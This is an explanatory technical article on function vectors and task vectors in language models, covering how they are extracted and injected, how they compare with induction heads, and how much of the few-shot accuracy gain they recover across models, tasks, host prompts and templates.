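# Where injected task vectors fall short of full in-context demonstrations

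## How demonstrations and injected vectors each convey a task

In-context learning is a large language model's ability to pick up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Given "happy → sad, good → bad, maximum → minimum, static →", a capable model continues with "dynamic", although nothing in the prompt mentions antonyms. The worked pairs are the demonstrations and "static" is the query. Few-shot accuracy is the share of queries that a model answers correctly with proper demonstrations in the prompt.

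In 2023, Todd, Li and colleagues (*Function Vectors in Large Language Models*) and Hendel, Geva and Globerson (*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*) found that part of this effect survives without the demonstrations. Both groups ran models on prompts like the one above, took a vector from the models' internal activations, and put it into the model while it processed "static →" on its own. The model tended to answer with an antonym. The injected vector is a list of numbers (4,096 of them in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters), and it usually recovers only part of the demonstrations' effect. Identifying what it might be missing requires knowing how a model uses demonstrations.

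### From the demonstrations to the last token

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token, its hidden state. The hidden state starts as an embedding of the token itself, and every layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use the name "residual stream" for this running sum. Whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them removes it again. In the notation of Todd and colleagues, the hidden state after layer $\ell$ is

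$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here $m_\ell$ is the output of the layer's multilayer perceptron, a small network that processes each token's state separately, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head $j$. Only the attention heads move information between tokens, so any information the final arrow gets from "happy → sad" must pass through an attention head at some layer.

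A head does this in two parts. From the state $x_i$ of the current token it computes a query vector $q_i = W_Q x_i$ (unrelated to the query word "static"), and from the state of the current token and each earlier one it computes a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$. The dot products of the query vector with the keys, after a softmax that turns them into positive weights summing to one, give the attention weights $A_{ij}$. The head then adds to the current token's state

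$$W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$$

Queries and keys settle which tokens the information comes from. Values and the output matrix $W_O$ settle what arrives.

In the antonym prompt, the model predicts the next token from the final hidden state at the last arrow. Todd and colleagues found that the ten most influential heads in GPT-J attend most strongly from that position to the answers in the demonstrations, "sad", "bad" and "minimum". By the middle layers, the hidden state at "sad" may represent more than that word, since heads in earlier layers could have brought in information from "happy". A head that attends to "sad" may therefore pick up something about how the two words relate.

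### Extracting and adding a function vector

Todd and colleagues' function vector is a sum of average head outputs. For a task $t$, say antonyms, they build 100 prompts with ten correct demonstrations each. They restrict these to prompts on which the model ranks the right answer first. For every head they average the output at the last token over this set $P_t$:

$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

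The word pairs and the query change from prompt to prompt while the task stays the same, so the mean keeps what the prompts have in common and loses most of what is specific to one query.

Most heads have little to do with the task, so the next job is to find those that do. For this Todd and colleagues use a shuffled-label prompt, such as "happy → minimum, good → sad, maximum → bad, static →". It has the same format, the same inputs and the same answers, but the pairs no longer show any rule, and the model puts less probability on "dynamic". They run this prompt $\tilde p$ again with a single head's output replaced by its mean from the correct prompts. The change in the probability of the right answer $y$ is the head's causal indirect effect:

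$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

where $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$. If "dynamic" had a probability of 10% on the shuffled prompt and 15% after the replacement, the effect would be 0.05. Those figures are invented, but the size is realistic: the highest average for any head in GPT-J is about 0.053.

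That average runs over the shuffled prompts of each task, and then over the whole collection of tasks $\mathcal{T}$:

$$\mathrm{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{tasks } t \in \mathcal{T}} \Big( \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{shuffled prompts } \tilde p \text{ of } t} \mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) \Big)$$

The GPT-J collection has 18 tasks with 25 shuffled prompts each, and every task asks for an answer that isn't already in the prompt. The heads with the highest averages are the function-vector heads. Todd and colleagues take about 2% of the heads in each model: 10 of 448 in GPT-J and 100 of 5,120 in Llama 2 70B, a larger open model from Meta. In GPT-J, the benefit of adding heads starts to level off at around ten for most tasks, though some keep improving.

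This selection could miss useful heads in two ways, which matters for any later shortfall. The same heads are used for every task, so a head that is vital for one task but inactive in the other 17 may be left out. Todd and colleagues' breakdown by task shows that the leading heads are fairly consistent from one task to the next, which makes this somewhat less of a concern, at least for tasks like these. The test also replaces one head at a time, so heads that help only in combination can score close to zero.

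With the set $\mathcal{A}$ of heads fixed, the function vector for the task is the sum of their means, and injection is an addition at the last token:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}, \qquad h'_\ell = h_\ell + v_t$$

The sum makes sense because all head outputs belong to the same vector space as the hidden state. Todd and colleagues add the vector about a third of the way through the model, at layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J and layer 26 of 80 in Llama 2 70B. The host prompt, which receives the vector, may be a bare query ("static →") or a prompt with shuffled labels.

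The function vector triggers a procedure that the model's weights already contain, and the host prompt supplies the word to apply it to. Adding a fixed vector $v$ to word embeddings could not turn words into their opposites, because happy + $v$ = sad and sad + $v$ = happy together force $v = 0$. The layers above the injection point therefore have to find the antonym, and the vector's effect falls to almost nothing when Todd and colleagues add it in the late layers. Their results for the query "static" in GPT-J also fit this account. The antonym vector raised the log probabilities of "evolving", "flexible" and "dynamic" by between 3.7 and 4.0, but barely changed that of "counterpart", one of the words obtained by decoding the vector directly into vocabulary.

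### Overwriting the hidden state instead

Todd and colleagues use selected attention heads, while Hendel and colleagues use a whole hidden state. They run a few-shot prompt whose last input is a dummy word such as "plum", and save the hidden state of the final arrow after the first $L$ layers as the task vector. Then they run "static →" without demonstrations and replace the arrow's hidden state at layer $L$ with the task vector. They choose $L$ for each model by accuracy on a development set, and the best layer is at a similar intermediate position in models of different sizes.

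The dummy word is there to keep the vector independent of the real query. Hendel and colleagues also tried blocking attention to the query during extraction, but this worked poorly. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) includes the same condition in its formal definition, where the vector comes from a separate prompt and so carries no explicit information about the test query.

Overwriting, unlike addition, discards whatever the first $L$ layers had gathered at the arrow about "static", so the later layers must read the word again from its own token, which is still in the prompt. However, the saved state includes the outputs of every head and every perceptron at that position up to layer $L$. The function vector can include the outputs of heads much deeper in the network, but it leaves out those of the perceptrons.

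Todd and colleagues also averaged the whole hidden state over antonym prompts and added the result to a query without demonstrations. At layer 12 of GPT-J, this produced correct antonyms 24.3% of the time, against about 48% with the function vector, which is built from selected attention heads. Selecting the right heads therefore improves accuracy considerably when the vector is added.

### Induction heads

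Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed induction heads as the mechanism of in-context learning before function-vector heads became a candidate. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat".

The circuit needs two heads in different layers. The first copies information about each token into the state of the token after it, so the state at "sat" contains information about "cat". When "cat" appears again, the second head, called the induction head, uses that information to attend to "sat" and makes "sat" more likely as the next token. The rule doesn't depend on the particular words, so Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. A head must show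 both prefix matching (it attends to the token that followed the current one last time) and copying (it makes that token more likely).

This rule gives the wrong answer on the antonym prompt if applied literally. The current token is an arrow, and earlier arrows preceded "sad", "bad" and "minimum", so a strict induction head would promote those three words and never "dynamic". Olsson and colleagues suggest that the same heads also complete looser patterns, in which the earlier items only resemble the current ones. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate group of "concept-level" induction heads that copy whole words or phrases and carry out tasks such as word-by-word translation. Here, "induction heads" means the token-level kind unless stated otherwise.

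Induction heads and function-vector heads are easy to confuse because both can attend to the answers in the demonstrations. Todd and colleagues found that three of the top ten heads in GPT-J have high prefix-matching scores (0.31 to 0.56) on random repeated tokens. Several of the others attend to the answers in few-shot prompts but show no prefix-matching pattern on random repeated tokens.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, made the comparison systematic across 12 models of between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. Their induction score uses 50 random tokens $r_1 \dots r_{50}$ followed by a repeat $r'_1 \dots r'_{50}$, and adds up the attention that a head places on the correct successor:

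$$S_I = \sum_{i=1}^{50} A_{r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$$

Yin and Steinhardt average each head's induction score over 1,000 sequences and normalise it to lie between 0 and 1. To identify function-vector heads, they use Todd and colleagues' causal test. The top 2% of heads on each score don't overlap at all in seven of the models, and overlap by 5–15% in the rest. The induction heads also tend to be in slightly earlier layers. But in most models the function-vector heads rank at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so the two groups are more the top scorers on two correlated measures than cleanly separate populations. When Yin and Steinhardt disable each group in turn, few-shot accuracy falls more without the function-vector heads.

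### What injection leaves out

When the prompt contains real demonstrations, every layer can attend to them. With a bare query and an injected vector, the model has only the query word "static", the arrow and the vector. Later layers cannot attend to "minimum" in a demonstration to determine what form an answer takes, or find the pair most similar to the query. Hendel and colleagues point out that, apart from token positions, their procedure amounts to blocking all attention to the demonstrations in layers above $L$. Injecting the vector into a prompt with shuffled labels is a less demanding test, because that prompt still shows the format and the possible answers, although its pairs are misleading.

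It is unclear how much the later layers need that access, but one experiment by Hendel and colleagues suggests that they often need little. They left demonstrations of one task in the prompt and injected the task vector of another. When the demonstrations picked the last item of a list and the vector was for picking the first, the model gave the first item 78% of the time. When the two tasks were changing verbs to the past tense and to the gerund, the model followed the vector 95% of the time. However, the experiment covers only three pairs of simple tasks with one-token answers, and a vector that overrides conflicting examples may still lack details that examples of its own task would have supplied.

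Injection also leaves every head outside the chosen set without demonstrations to draw from. In GPT-J, 438 such heads still run on the bare query. With Hendel and colleagues' vector, which heads are cut off from the examples depends instead on their layer. All heads at the arrow up to layer $L$ contribute to the saved state, and those above it receive nothing directly from the examples. Both methods also act only at the last token. In a few-shot prompt, the word "static" comes after the demonstrations, so its hidden state can take in information from them before the arrow attends to it. After injection into a bare query, the hidden state of "static" is the same as if no task had been set.

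The three GPT-J heads that are also strong prefix matchers sit in layers 8, 12 and 24, but the function vector adds all their contributions at layer 9, fifteen layers early for the last head. To test whether this does harm, Todd and colleagues instead added each head's mean output at its own layer. On bare queries, this matched the single vector for most of six tasks, but did worse on English–French translation and better on past tense. On shuffled-label prompts, the two methods performed the same. For simple tasks, then, using a single layer seems to do little harm.

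Averaging may lose more information. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that even a task vector from a single prompt is a linear combination of the demonstrations before it, which would already blend the pairs. The function vector is also averaged over a hundred prompts. In a real few-shot prompt, a head's attention weights depend on the state at the last arrow, which can already reflect the query, so the head may weight the demonstrations differently for "static" and "happy", whereas the injected mean is the same for both.

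## Measuring how much of the few-shot gain a vector recovers

If an injected vector lacks something that the demonstrations supply, accuracy should fall short of few-shot accuracy. The raw shortfall is hard to compare across models, though, because some models already answer many queries with no help at all. The recovery ratio corrects for this by dividing the vector's gain by the demonstrations' gain:

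$$R = \frac{A_{\text{vector}} - A_{\text{host}}}{A_{\text{few-shot}} - A_{\text{host}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{host}}$ is the accuracy on the host prompt alone, $A_{\text{vector}}$ is the accuracy after injecting the vector into that prompt, and $A_{\text{few-shot}}$ is the few-shot accuracy. The ratio is 0 if the vector doesn't change accuracy, 1 if it does as well as the demonstrations, and negative if it lowers accuracy.

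Todd and colleagues don't calculate this ratio, but their results on bare queries contain the necessary figures. They average over six tasks: antonyms, capitalising a word, naming a country's capital, translating from English to French, forming the past tense and forming the plural. They test only queries that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations in the prompt, so few-shot accuracy is 100% by construction. For GPT-J, this gives

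$$R = \frac{57.5 - 5.5}{100 - 5.5} = \frac{52}{94.5} \approx 55\%$$

| Model and vector | Bare query | With vector | Recovery ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, function vector | 5.5% | 57.5% | 55% |
| GPT-J, average hidden state | 5.5% | 9.5% | 4% |
| GPT-NeoX, function vector | 6.7% | 57.1% | 54% |
| Llama 2 70B, function vector | 8.2% | 83.8% | 82% |

Size alone doesn't seem to explain why Llama 2 70B does so much better. GPT-NeoX has 20 billion parameters, over three times as many as GPT-J, but its ratio is no higher. Llama 2 was also trained on about five times as much text as GPT-J, and three models are too few to separate the effect of size from the effect of training text.

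The ratio depends heavily on the host prompt. With a shuffled-label prompt as host, the same GPT-J vector has a ratio of about 85%. A vector can also add less to a strong model. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) compares vectors built from two groups of heads, one that helps the model recognise the task and one that helps it learn the mapping. The recognition vectors work much better in most models, but not in two Qwen models, which already answer more than 20% of bare queries correctly. The proposed explanation is that these models recognise the task without help. Dividing by the remaining room for improvement doesn't fully correct for this, since the queries a model still gets wrong may need a different kind of help.

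### Which queries and answers count

The filter on test queries simplifies the arithmetic but limits what the ratio can measure. It removes queries that the model gets wrong even with demonstrations, so the vector's performance on them doesn't affect the ratio. Because the filter fixes few-shot accuracy at 100%, the ratio can never exceed 1.

To see whether the filter mattered, Todd and colleagues repeated the GPT-J test on all queries. Accuracy with the vector hardly changed, dropping slightly on a few tasks. But few-shot accuracy must fall below 100% once the failed queries are included. Suppose it fell to 80% (an invented figure) while the other two accuracies stayed the same. The ratio would then be 52/74.5, or about 70% instead of 55%. The filter therefore seems more likely to exaggerate GPT-J's shortfall than to hide it.

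Scoring can also distort the ratio, because Todd and colleagues check only the first token of each answer. When asked for the capital of South Africa, the model gets full credit for predicting "Pret", even if it would not have gone on to complete "Pretoria". This affects many translations and capital cities, but not antonyms, because that dataset contains only single-token words. Few-shot answers are scored the same way, so the ratio is too high only if the model is more likely to start an answer correctly and then get the rest wrong when it is given the vector instead of demonstrations.

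Another test by Todd and colleagues suggests that this isn't a serious problem. They placed English words in ordinary sentences such as "The word 'x', means", added the French vector at the last token and at every token generated after it, and checked whether the complete translation appeared within five tokens. GPT-J produced it 51.2% of the time with that sentence, and between 19.0% and 45.6% of the time with four others. On bare queries, where only the first token had to match, it was correct 44.7% of the time. The tests differ too much for a precise comparison, but if the vector could only make the model start French words, the results on the sentences would have been far worse.

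Scoring can also be too strict. The dataset lists only one French translation for "advertisement", *publicité*. Adding the vector also promotes "ann" and "annon", which begin the equally valid *annonce*, but a model that produced either would get no credit.

### Layer, strength and number of heads

Todd and colleagues use a fixed layer and an unscaled vector, which won't be the best choices for every task, so their figures are closer to a lower bound on what the vector can do. Later work often searches for better settings. For example, *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) takes a function vector from a single prompt instead of an average and multiplies it by a scaling factor before adding it. It then scores the vector's quality using a sweep over layers and scaling factors. A sweep is a better test of what a vector contains, but a fixed setting better shows how it performs without tuning.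 The best result of a large sweep can also be partly luck, unless researchers choose the setting on separate queries.

The strength at which a vector is added can greatly affect accuracy. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model, on two abstract rules in which the last item repeats the first (ABA) or the second (ABB). Adding the function vector at 25 times its normal strength raised accuracy without demonstrations from 1% to 86% on ABA and from 11% to 89% on ABB. Random vectors of the same length lowered accuracy to 0.5%, so the vector's length alone can't explain the gain. But *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) found that changing the strength of function vectors produced incoherent text. The two experiments used different models and tasks,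 and probably no single strength suits all of them.

Summing the heads into one vector may also reduce accuracy. Todd and colleagues found that injecting each head's output at its own layer made little difference overall. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports a clearer advantage for separate layers, with an average score of 0.570 against 0.442 over 72 paired comparisons. Some of the shortfall that looks like missing information may therefore come from injecting everything at a single layer.

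Adding more heads doesn't always help. In *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025), which applies the method to a model that processes images, accuracy peaks between 6 and 12 heads, then gradually declines as less informative heads are added to the sum. How the heads are chosen also matters. In the *Attention Mean Fields* experiments, choosing heads by the raw size of their outputs reduced accuracy on capital cities to zero at every injection strength, because some heads have large outputs for reasons unrelated to the task.

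In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested how much tuning can help, using up to 36 models from 14 families and 11 word-pair tasks. For function vectors, they searched over every layer, between 2 and 1,024 heads, and strengths from 0.5 to 64. They included the high strengths because a sum over a few heads can have a small norm compared with the hidden state it is added to.

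In *Steering off Course*, several model families showed no improvement, or even a decline, with at least one of the three steering methods tested. Da Silva and colleagues cite Mistral-v0.3 7B and Llama-3.1 70B Instruct as examples of unreliable behaviour with function vectors. They acknowledge that they couldn't try every combination of settings, so a better one may exist for some of these models. Still, their search was large enough that a poorly chosen layer is unlikely to fully explain the remaining failures.

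### The choice of tasks

An average over six tasks can hide wide variation. With the GPT-J vector, Todd and colleagues report accuracies of 83.2% on capital cities and 70.5% on capitalisation, but only 19.7% on the past tense. When few-shot accuracy is 100%, the recovery ratio can't exceed the vector's accuracy, so the vector recovers at most a fifth of the gain on the past tense. On 34 additional tasks, average accuracy was 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2 70B. Both averages are lower than on the original six tasks, which suggests they are a somewhat favourable sample.

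On four tasks, the GPT-J vector had little effect at any layer:

- putting the first letter of a word in lower case
- naming the sport that an athlete plays
- giving a synonym
- labelling a film review as positive or negative.

These tasks have no obvious feature in common. Lower-casing a letter is the reverse of capitalising it, and recalling an athlete's sport looks much like recalling a country's capital, yet the vector does well on capitalisation and capital cities. GPT-J can also do these tasks with demonstrations. Todd and colleagues left out any task on which ten demonstrations didn't beat always guessing the most common answer. The ratios are much lower still for text classification more broadly, as the section on classification describes.

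Brumley and colleagues made an early attempt to find out which kinds of task suit function vectors. They compared function vectors with in-context vectors, an alternative that Liu and colleagues had introduced shortly before. An in-context vector summarises how the model's activations differ between paired texts, one with the desired property and one without. The method adds this vector at every layer and every token.

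The comparison covered four word tasks (antonyms, capitalisation, capital cities and synonyms) and two that require rewriting a whole sentence. Function vectors did better than in-context vectors on all four word tasks. On capitalisation, for example, Llama 2-Chat 7B went from 28.8% to 97.1% with the function vector, while the best in-context vector reached 66.5%. In-context vectors did better on the rewriting tasks. The model turned a negative review into a positive text 23.8% of the time without a vector, 15.4% with the function vector and 86.5% with the in-context vector. The function vector's recovery ratio would therefore be negative if demonstrations help at all. However, the text from the in-context vector was much more repetitive, and these success rates exclude the most repetitive outputs.

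The comparison was also uneven. Brumley and colleagues tuned the strength of the in-context vectors and the number of demonstrations behind them, but in the main test they always added function vectors at layer 11, Todd and colleagues' default. Moving the function vector to a middle layer improved performance on the rewriting tasks by about 10%, and adding it at two middle layers improved it by up to 21%. On the word tasks, no other location worked better than layer 11. That layer thus seems well suited to mapping one word to another, but using it for rewriting partly caused the weak results there.

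Brumley and colleagues' explanation is that a few attention heads carry out the word tasks but not the rewriting tasks. They found that function vectors worked well where the 20 most influential heads had large causal effects, and badly where those effects were small. They infer that attention alone doesn't carry out the rewriting tasks. The correlation may be sound, but it doesn't establish that inference. The causal test measures changes in the probability of a particular answer, and a polite rewrite of a rude sentence can begin in many ways. A head could therefore be important for rewriting and still have little effect on any one opening word.

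### When a vector raises accuracy by doing a different task

A good average can hide failures on individual queries. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites Brumley and colleagues, among others, as evidence that vectors that help on average often have no effect on some samples and hurt performance on others. An average can also rise because the vector makes the model perform a different task from the one in the demonstrations.

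A study posted on an online forum in 2026 tested function vectors in Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. Each of its twelve tasks moves a month forward by a fixed number of months $k$, from 0 to 11. With $k = 3$, for example, March becomes June and November becomes February. The researchers extracted vectors for all twelve tasks from six sets of prompts, which differed in which months the demonstrations could use. They then injected the vectors into queries for all twelve months, without demonstrations.

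The vectors passed the usual checks. The model could do the tasks from demonstrations, including for months that the demonstrations didn't contain. Vectors from separate halves of the prompts were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98. Injecting the vectors also raised accuracy. The worst set, taken from demonstrations that used only September to December, still raised it from 0.08 to 0.26 and made the correct answer 3.3 times as likely.

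The results looked very different when the researchers examined the answers themselves. With those vectors, 95% of the answers were a month next to the one in the query, whatever the value of $k$. The researchers measured this with a margin, the share of correct answers minus the share of neighbouring months. They left out shifts of 0, 1 and 11, where the correct answer is the query month or one of its neighbours. A margin of +1 means the vector always produces the intended shift, and −1 means it always produces a neighbour.

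| Months used in demonstrations | Average distinct months per prompt | Few-shot accuracy on the hardest shift | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 8.6 | 0.38 | +0.35 |
| Set of 9 | 7.1 | 0.44 | +0.34 |
| January to June | 4.9 | 0.83 | −0.31 |
| July to December | 4.9 | 0.81 | −0.46 |
| January to April | 3.0 | 0.61 | −0.70 |
| September to December | 3.0 | 0.54 | −0.94 |

Accuracy could rise this much even if the vector almost completely failed to represent the shift. A model that got the three excluded shifts right and the other nine wrong would score 3/12, or 0.25, close to the 0.26 measured. The researchers also tried tuning the layer, strength and vector for the sets with negative margins, but none of the 672 combinations produced a positive margin.

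The vectors with the wrong behaviour also came from the prompts with higher few-shot accuracy, so a check on few-shot accuracy would have favoured them. Having fewer distinct months in the prompt seems to make the task easier for the model but the extracted vector less specific.

This is a single study of one small model and one family of tasks, and months have unusually obvious rival rules in "next month" and "previous month". But the same problem could arise with other tasks. For example, a vector that made a model name a country's largest city would score well on capitals, because in most countries the largest city is the capital. In Todd and colleagues' results for South Africa, the capital-city vector boosted the beginning of "Pretoria" most, but it boosted the beginnings of "Johannesburg", "Durban" and "Cape Town" nearly as much. Demonstrations might do the same, so this doesn't prove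 that the vector represents a different rule. But accuracy alone can't show that a vector represents the same task as the demonstrations. The test also needs queries on which the plausible rival rules give different answers.

### Three meanings of "gap"

A vector can fall short of demonstrations in at least three ways, each requiring different evidence. The simplest is lower accuracy, which the recovery ratio measures. GPT-J's 55% reflects this kind of gap, and choosing a better layer, changing the strength or injecting each head separately might reduce it.

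The vector may also give the possible next tokens different probabilities than demonstrations do. Accuracy depends only on which token is most likely, so it can miss these differences. If the right answer has a probability of 90% with demonstrations and 30% with the vector, both count as correct as long as no other token is more likely. Accuracy can also hide a vector's effect when the answer is wrong. GPT-J with the French vector gets "wolf" wrong, although the vector raises the log probability of "lou", the start of *loup*, by 6.3. Todd and colleagues measured that change against the bare query. Finding a gap between the vector and real demonstrations would require comparing the distributions they produce.

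Finally, a vector may fail on a whole class of tasks while doing well on others. An average ratio of 50% could mean that the vector recovers half the gain on every task, or all of it on half the tasks and nothing on the rest. Only results for each task can distinguish the two. Consistent failure on one class suggests that the vector may lack something those tasks need, but doesn't prove it. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) decoded the intermediate states of six models into vocabulary across 12 tasks. Contrary to his expectation, failed injections did not coincide with an absence of task information in the decoded states.

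## Output format and the set of possible answers

Demonstrations convey a task's output format and label space as well as its rule. Suppose a prompt contains a few film reviews, each followed by "Sentiment: positive" or "Sentiment: negative". The format is this layout, including the use of a single lower-case word as the answer. The label space is the set of allowed answers, here "positive" and "negative". The input-label mapping is the rule that assigns one of them to each review. If a model responds to an enthusiastic review with "great", its answer matches the sentiment but is outside the label space, whereas "negative" fits the format and label space but gets the mapping wrong.

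Researchers have studied what demonstrations contribute by damaging one part of them and leaving the others intact. Min and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, looked separately at the inputs, the labels, the template and the number of demonstrations. According to *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, this early work found that models still get a fair number of answers right when the demonstrations pair inputs with the wrong labels, so part of the benefit can't come from the mapping from inputs to labels. Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore divided in-context learning into task recognition, which finds the label space, and task learning, which finds the mapping.

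How much accuracy a model keeps when its demonstrations have wrong labels depends heavily on the task. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, tested 50 tasks, mostly simple ones on single words or short lists. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 82.1% with ten correct demonstrations, 19.9% with shuffled labels and 12.8% with no demonstrations. For the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, demonstrations with shuffled labels were no better than none (15.4% against 15.3%). These results limit the earlier finding but don't contradict it, because Davidson and colleagues left out six classification tasks. Knowing the label space should help most in classification, where a guess between two labels is right half the time.

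### The same vector in two host prompts

A shuffled-label prompt still shows the format and the possible answers, while a bare query has only "Q:" and "A:" around the query word. Injecting the same vector into both prompts therefore gives a first indication of what information the vector lacks. Todd and colleagues made this comparison on the same filtered queries as before, so few-shot accuracy is again 100%.

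| Vector and tasks | Shuffled labels, no vector | Shuffled labels, with vector | Bare query, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, function vector, 6 tasks | 39.1% | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J, average hidden state, 6 tasks | 39.1% | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-NeoX, function vector, 6 tasks | 32.5% | 90.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B, function vector, 6 tasks | 52.3% | 96.5% | 83.8% |
| GPT-J, function vector, 34 further tasks | – | 80.4% | 46.1% |
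| Llama 2 70B, function vector, 34 further tasks | – | 93.0% | 74.2% |

Every vector does better in the shuffled-label prompt than on bare queries. For the function vector on the six main tasks, the recovery ratio rises from 54% to 86% in GPT-NeoX and from 82% to 93% in Llama 2 70B. The error rate falls by 78% in all three models. In GPT-J, for example, it falls from 42.5% to 9.2%. On the 34 further tasks, the error rate falls by 64% in GPT-J and 73% in Llama 2 70B.

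In GPT-J, shuffled demonstrations add 33.3 percentage points when the vector is present and 33.6 when it isn't, so the vector hardly replaces them. If it already supplied everything they supply, adding them should change little, and might even do harm because their pairs are misleading. The simplest interpretation is that the vector conveys the mapping well, but the output format and the set of possible answers less well. Much of the shortfall on bare queries would then come from missing information about what an answer should look like.

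### Other differences between the hosts

That interpretation isn't quite right to assume that the shuffled demonstrations contribute only the format and the label space, because they also show ten inputs. Ten present-tense verbs and ten past-tense verbs suggest the task in any order, and Todd and colleagues acknowledge, citing Min and colleagues, that a model can guess some tasks from incorrect labels. GPT-J's 39.1% without a vector probably includes such guesses. Randomly reordering ten answers also leaves, on average, one of them beside its original input. The host prompt may therefore supply part of the mapping.

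The pattern could also arise solely because the attention heads that convey the output format and label space are left out of the vector. Todd and colleagues select heads with a causal test on shuffled-label prompts, which leave the format and label space intact. A head that conveys only those would have little to restore, so it would score low and be excluded, even if it mattered a great deal on a bare query.

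Head selection doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because GPT-J's average hidden state, which involves no selection of heads, has a recovery ratio of only 4% on bare queries, against 66% with shuffled labels. One possible reason is that the hidden state at the end of a shuffled-label prompt already resembles the average. Adding the two would then mostly make the state longer, and the rescaling that a transformer applies before each layer largely cancels a change in length. On a bare query, the sum blends two dissimilar states. Function vectors might have a milder version of the same problem, because they too come from prompts with ten demonstrations.

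A cleaner test would supply the possible answers and the output format separately. One host prompt could list the possible answers without any inputs, and another could keep the format but demonstrate an unrelated task. If the vector lacked only the set of possible answers, the list should close most of the gap with full demonstrations. The unrelated demonstrations should help only if the vector lacked the format.

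### Output words inside the vector

Function vectors contain some information about the label space. Todd and colleagues passed each GPT-J vector through the model's output layer, as if it were the final hidden state, and looked at the most probable tokens. The plural vector gave "cards", "stocks" and "helmets", the past-tense vector gave "received", "changed" and "killed", and the capital-city vector gave "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". For these tasks, the top tokens are the kind of word the task asks for, although they aren't answers to any particular query.

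Decoding works less well for other tasks. The antonym vector decodes to words about opposition, such as "lesser" and "negate", and the French vector decodes to meaningless fragments. But GPT-J produces French when given the French vector, so the vector must encode this information in a form that only the later layers can convert into French words. Decoding can therefore miss some of the information a vector contains about the output.

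To find out whether the output words are enough, Todd and colleagues tried to rebuild each function vector from them. They took the decoded distribution $D(v_t)$ and kept only its 100 most probable tokens, which gives a distribution $Q_{t,100}$. They then searched for a new vector that decodes to the same distribution:

$$\hat v_{t,100} = \arg\min_v \; \mathrm{CE}\big(Q_{t,100},\, D(v)\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy, which measures the mismatch between two distributions. The distributions matched nearly perfectly for all six tasks. Todd and colleagues injected the rebuilt vectors into bare queries, and repeated the procedure with all of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

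| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital cities | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| Capitalisation | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Antonyms | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Plurals | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |

With the top 100 tokens, the vector for capital cities keeps 70% of its accuracy, the plural vector about half, and the antonym vector only a tenth. This ordering makes sense if the set of possible answers matters more for some tasks than for others. If the query is "France" and the answer must be a capital city, the model needs almost no further information about the task. Antonyms can be almost any word, so a list of likely answers doesn't help much, and the vector has to convey the relation itself.

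The results for the full vocabulary are harder to interpret. GPT-J's hidden state has 4,096 dimensions, so a vector that matches the original on 50,000 tokens can differ little from it in direction. The high accuracy on antonyms and French may only mean that the search nearly recovered the original vector. Matching more tokens also halves the accuracy on capital cities, which is strange, although both figures vary widely between runs (standard deviations of 18.5 and 15.1 percentage points). The results with 100 tokens are clearer and support Todd and colleagues' conclusion that a function vector usually needs something beyond its most probable output words.

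### Changing the template

Moving a vector to a different prompt layout tests more directly whether it depends on format. Todd and colleagues extracted GPT-J's vectors from prompts that mark inputs with "Q:" and answers with "A:", then injected them into 20 other templates, which used labels such as "input" and "output" or an arrow between the words. The vectors raised average accuracy on the six tasks from 6.2% to 40.0% on queries without examples, and from 32.3% to 76.2% on prompts whose examples had shuffled labels.

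Todd and colleagues describe this performance as similar to that with the original template, but it is 17.5 points lower on bare queries and 14.6 points lower with shuffled labels. Performance also varies widely between templates, and some may simply be harder for GPT-J. The drop with shuffled labels is more interesting because that prompt shows the new template ten times before the query, which evidently doesn't make up for everything lost by using a vector from another template.

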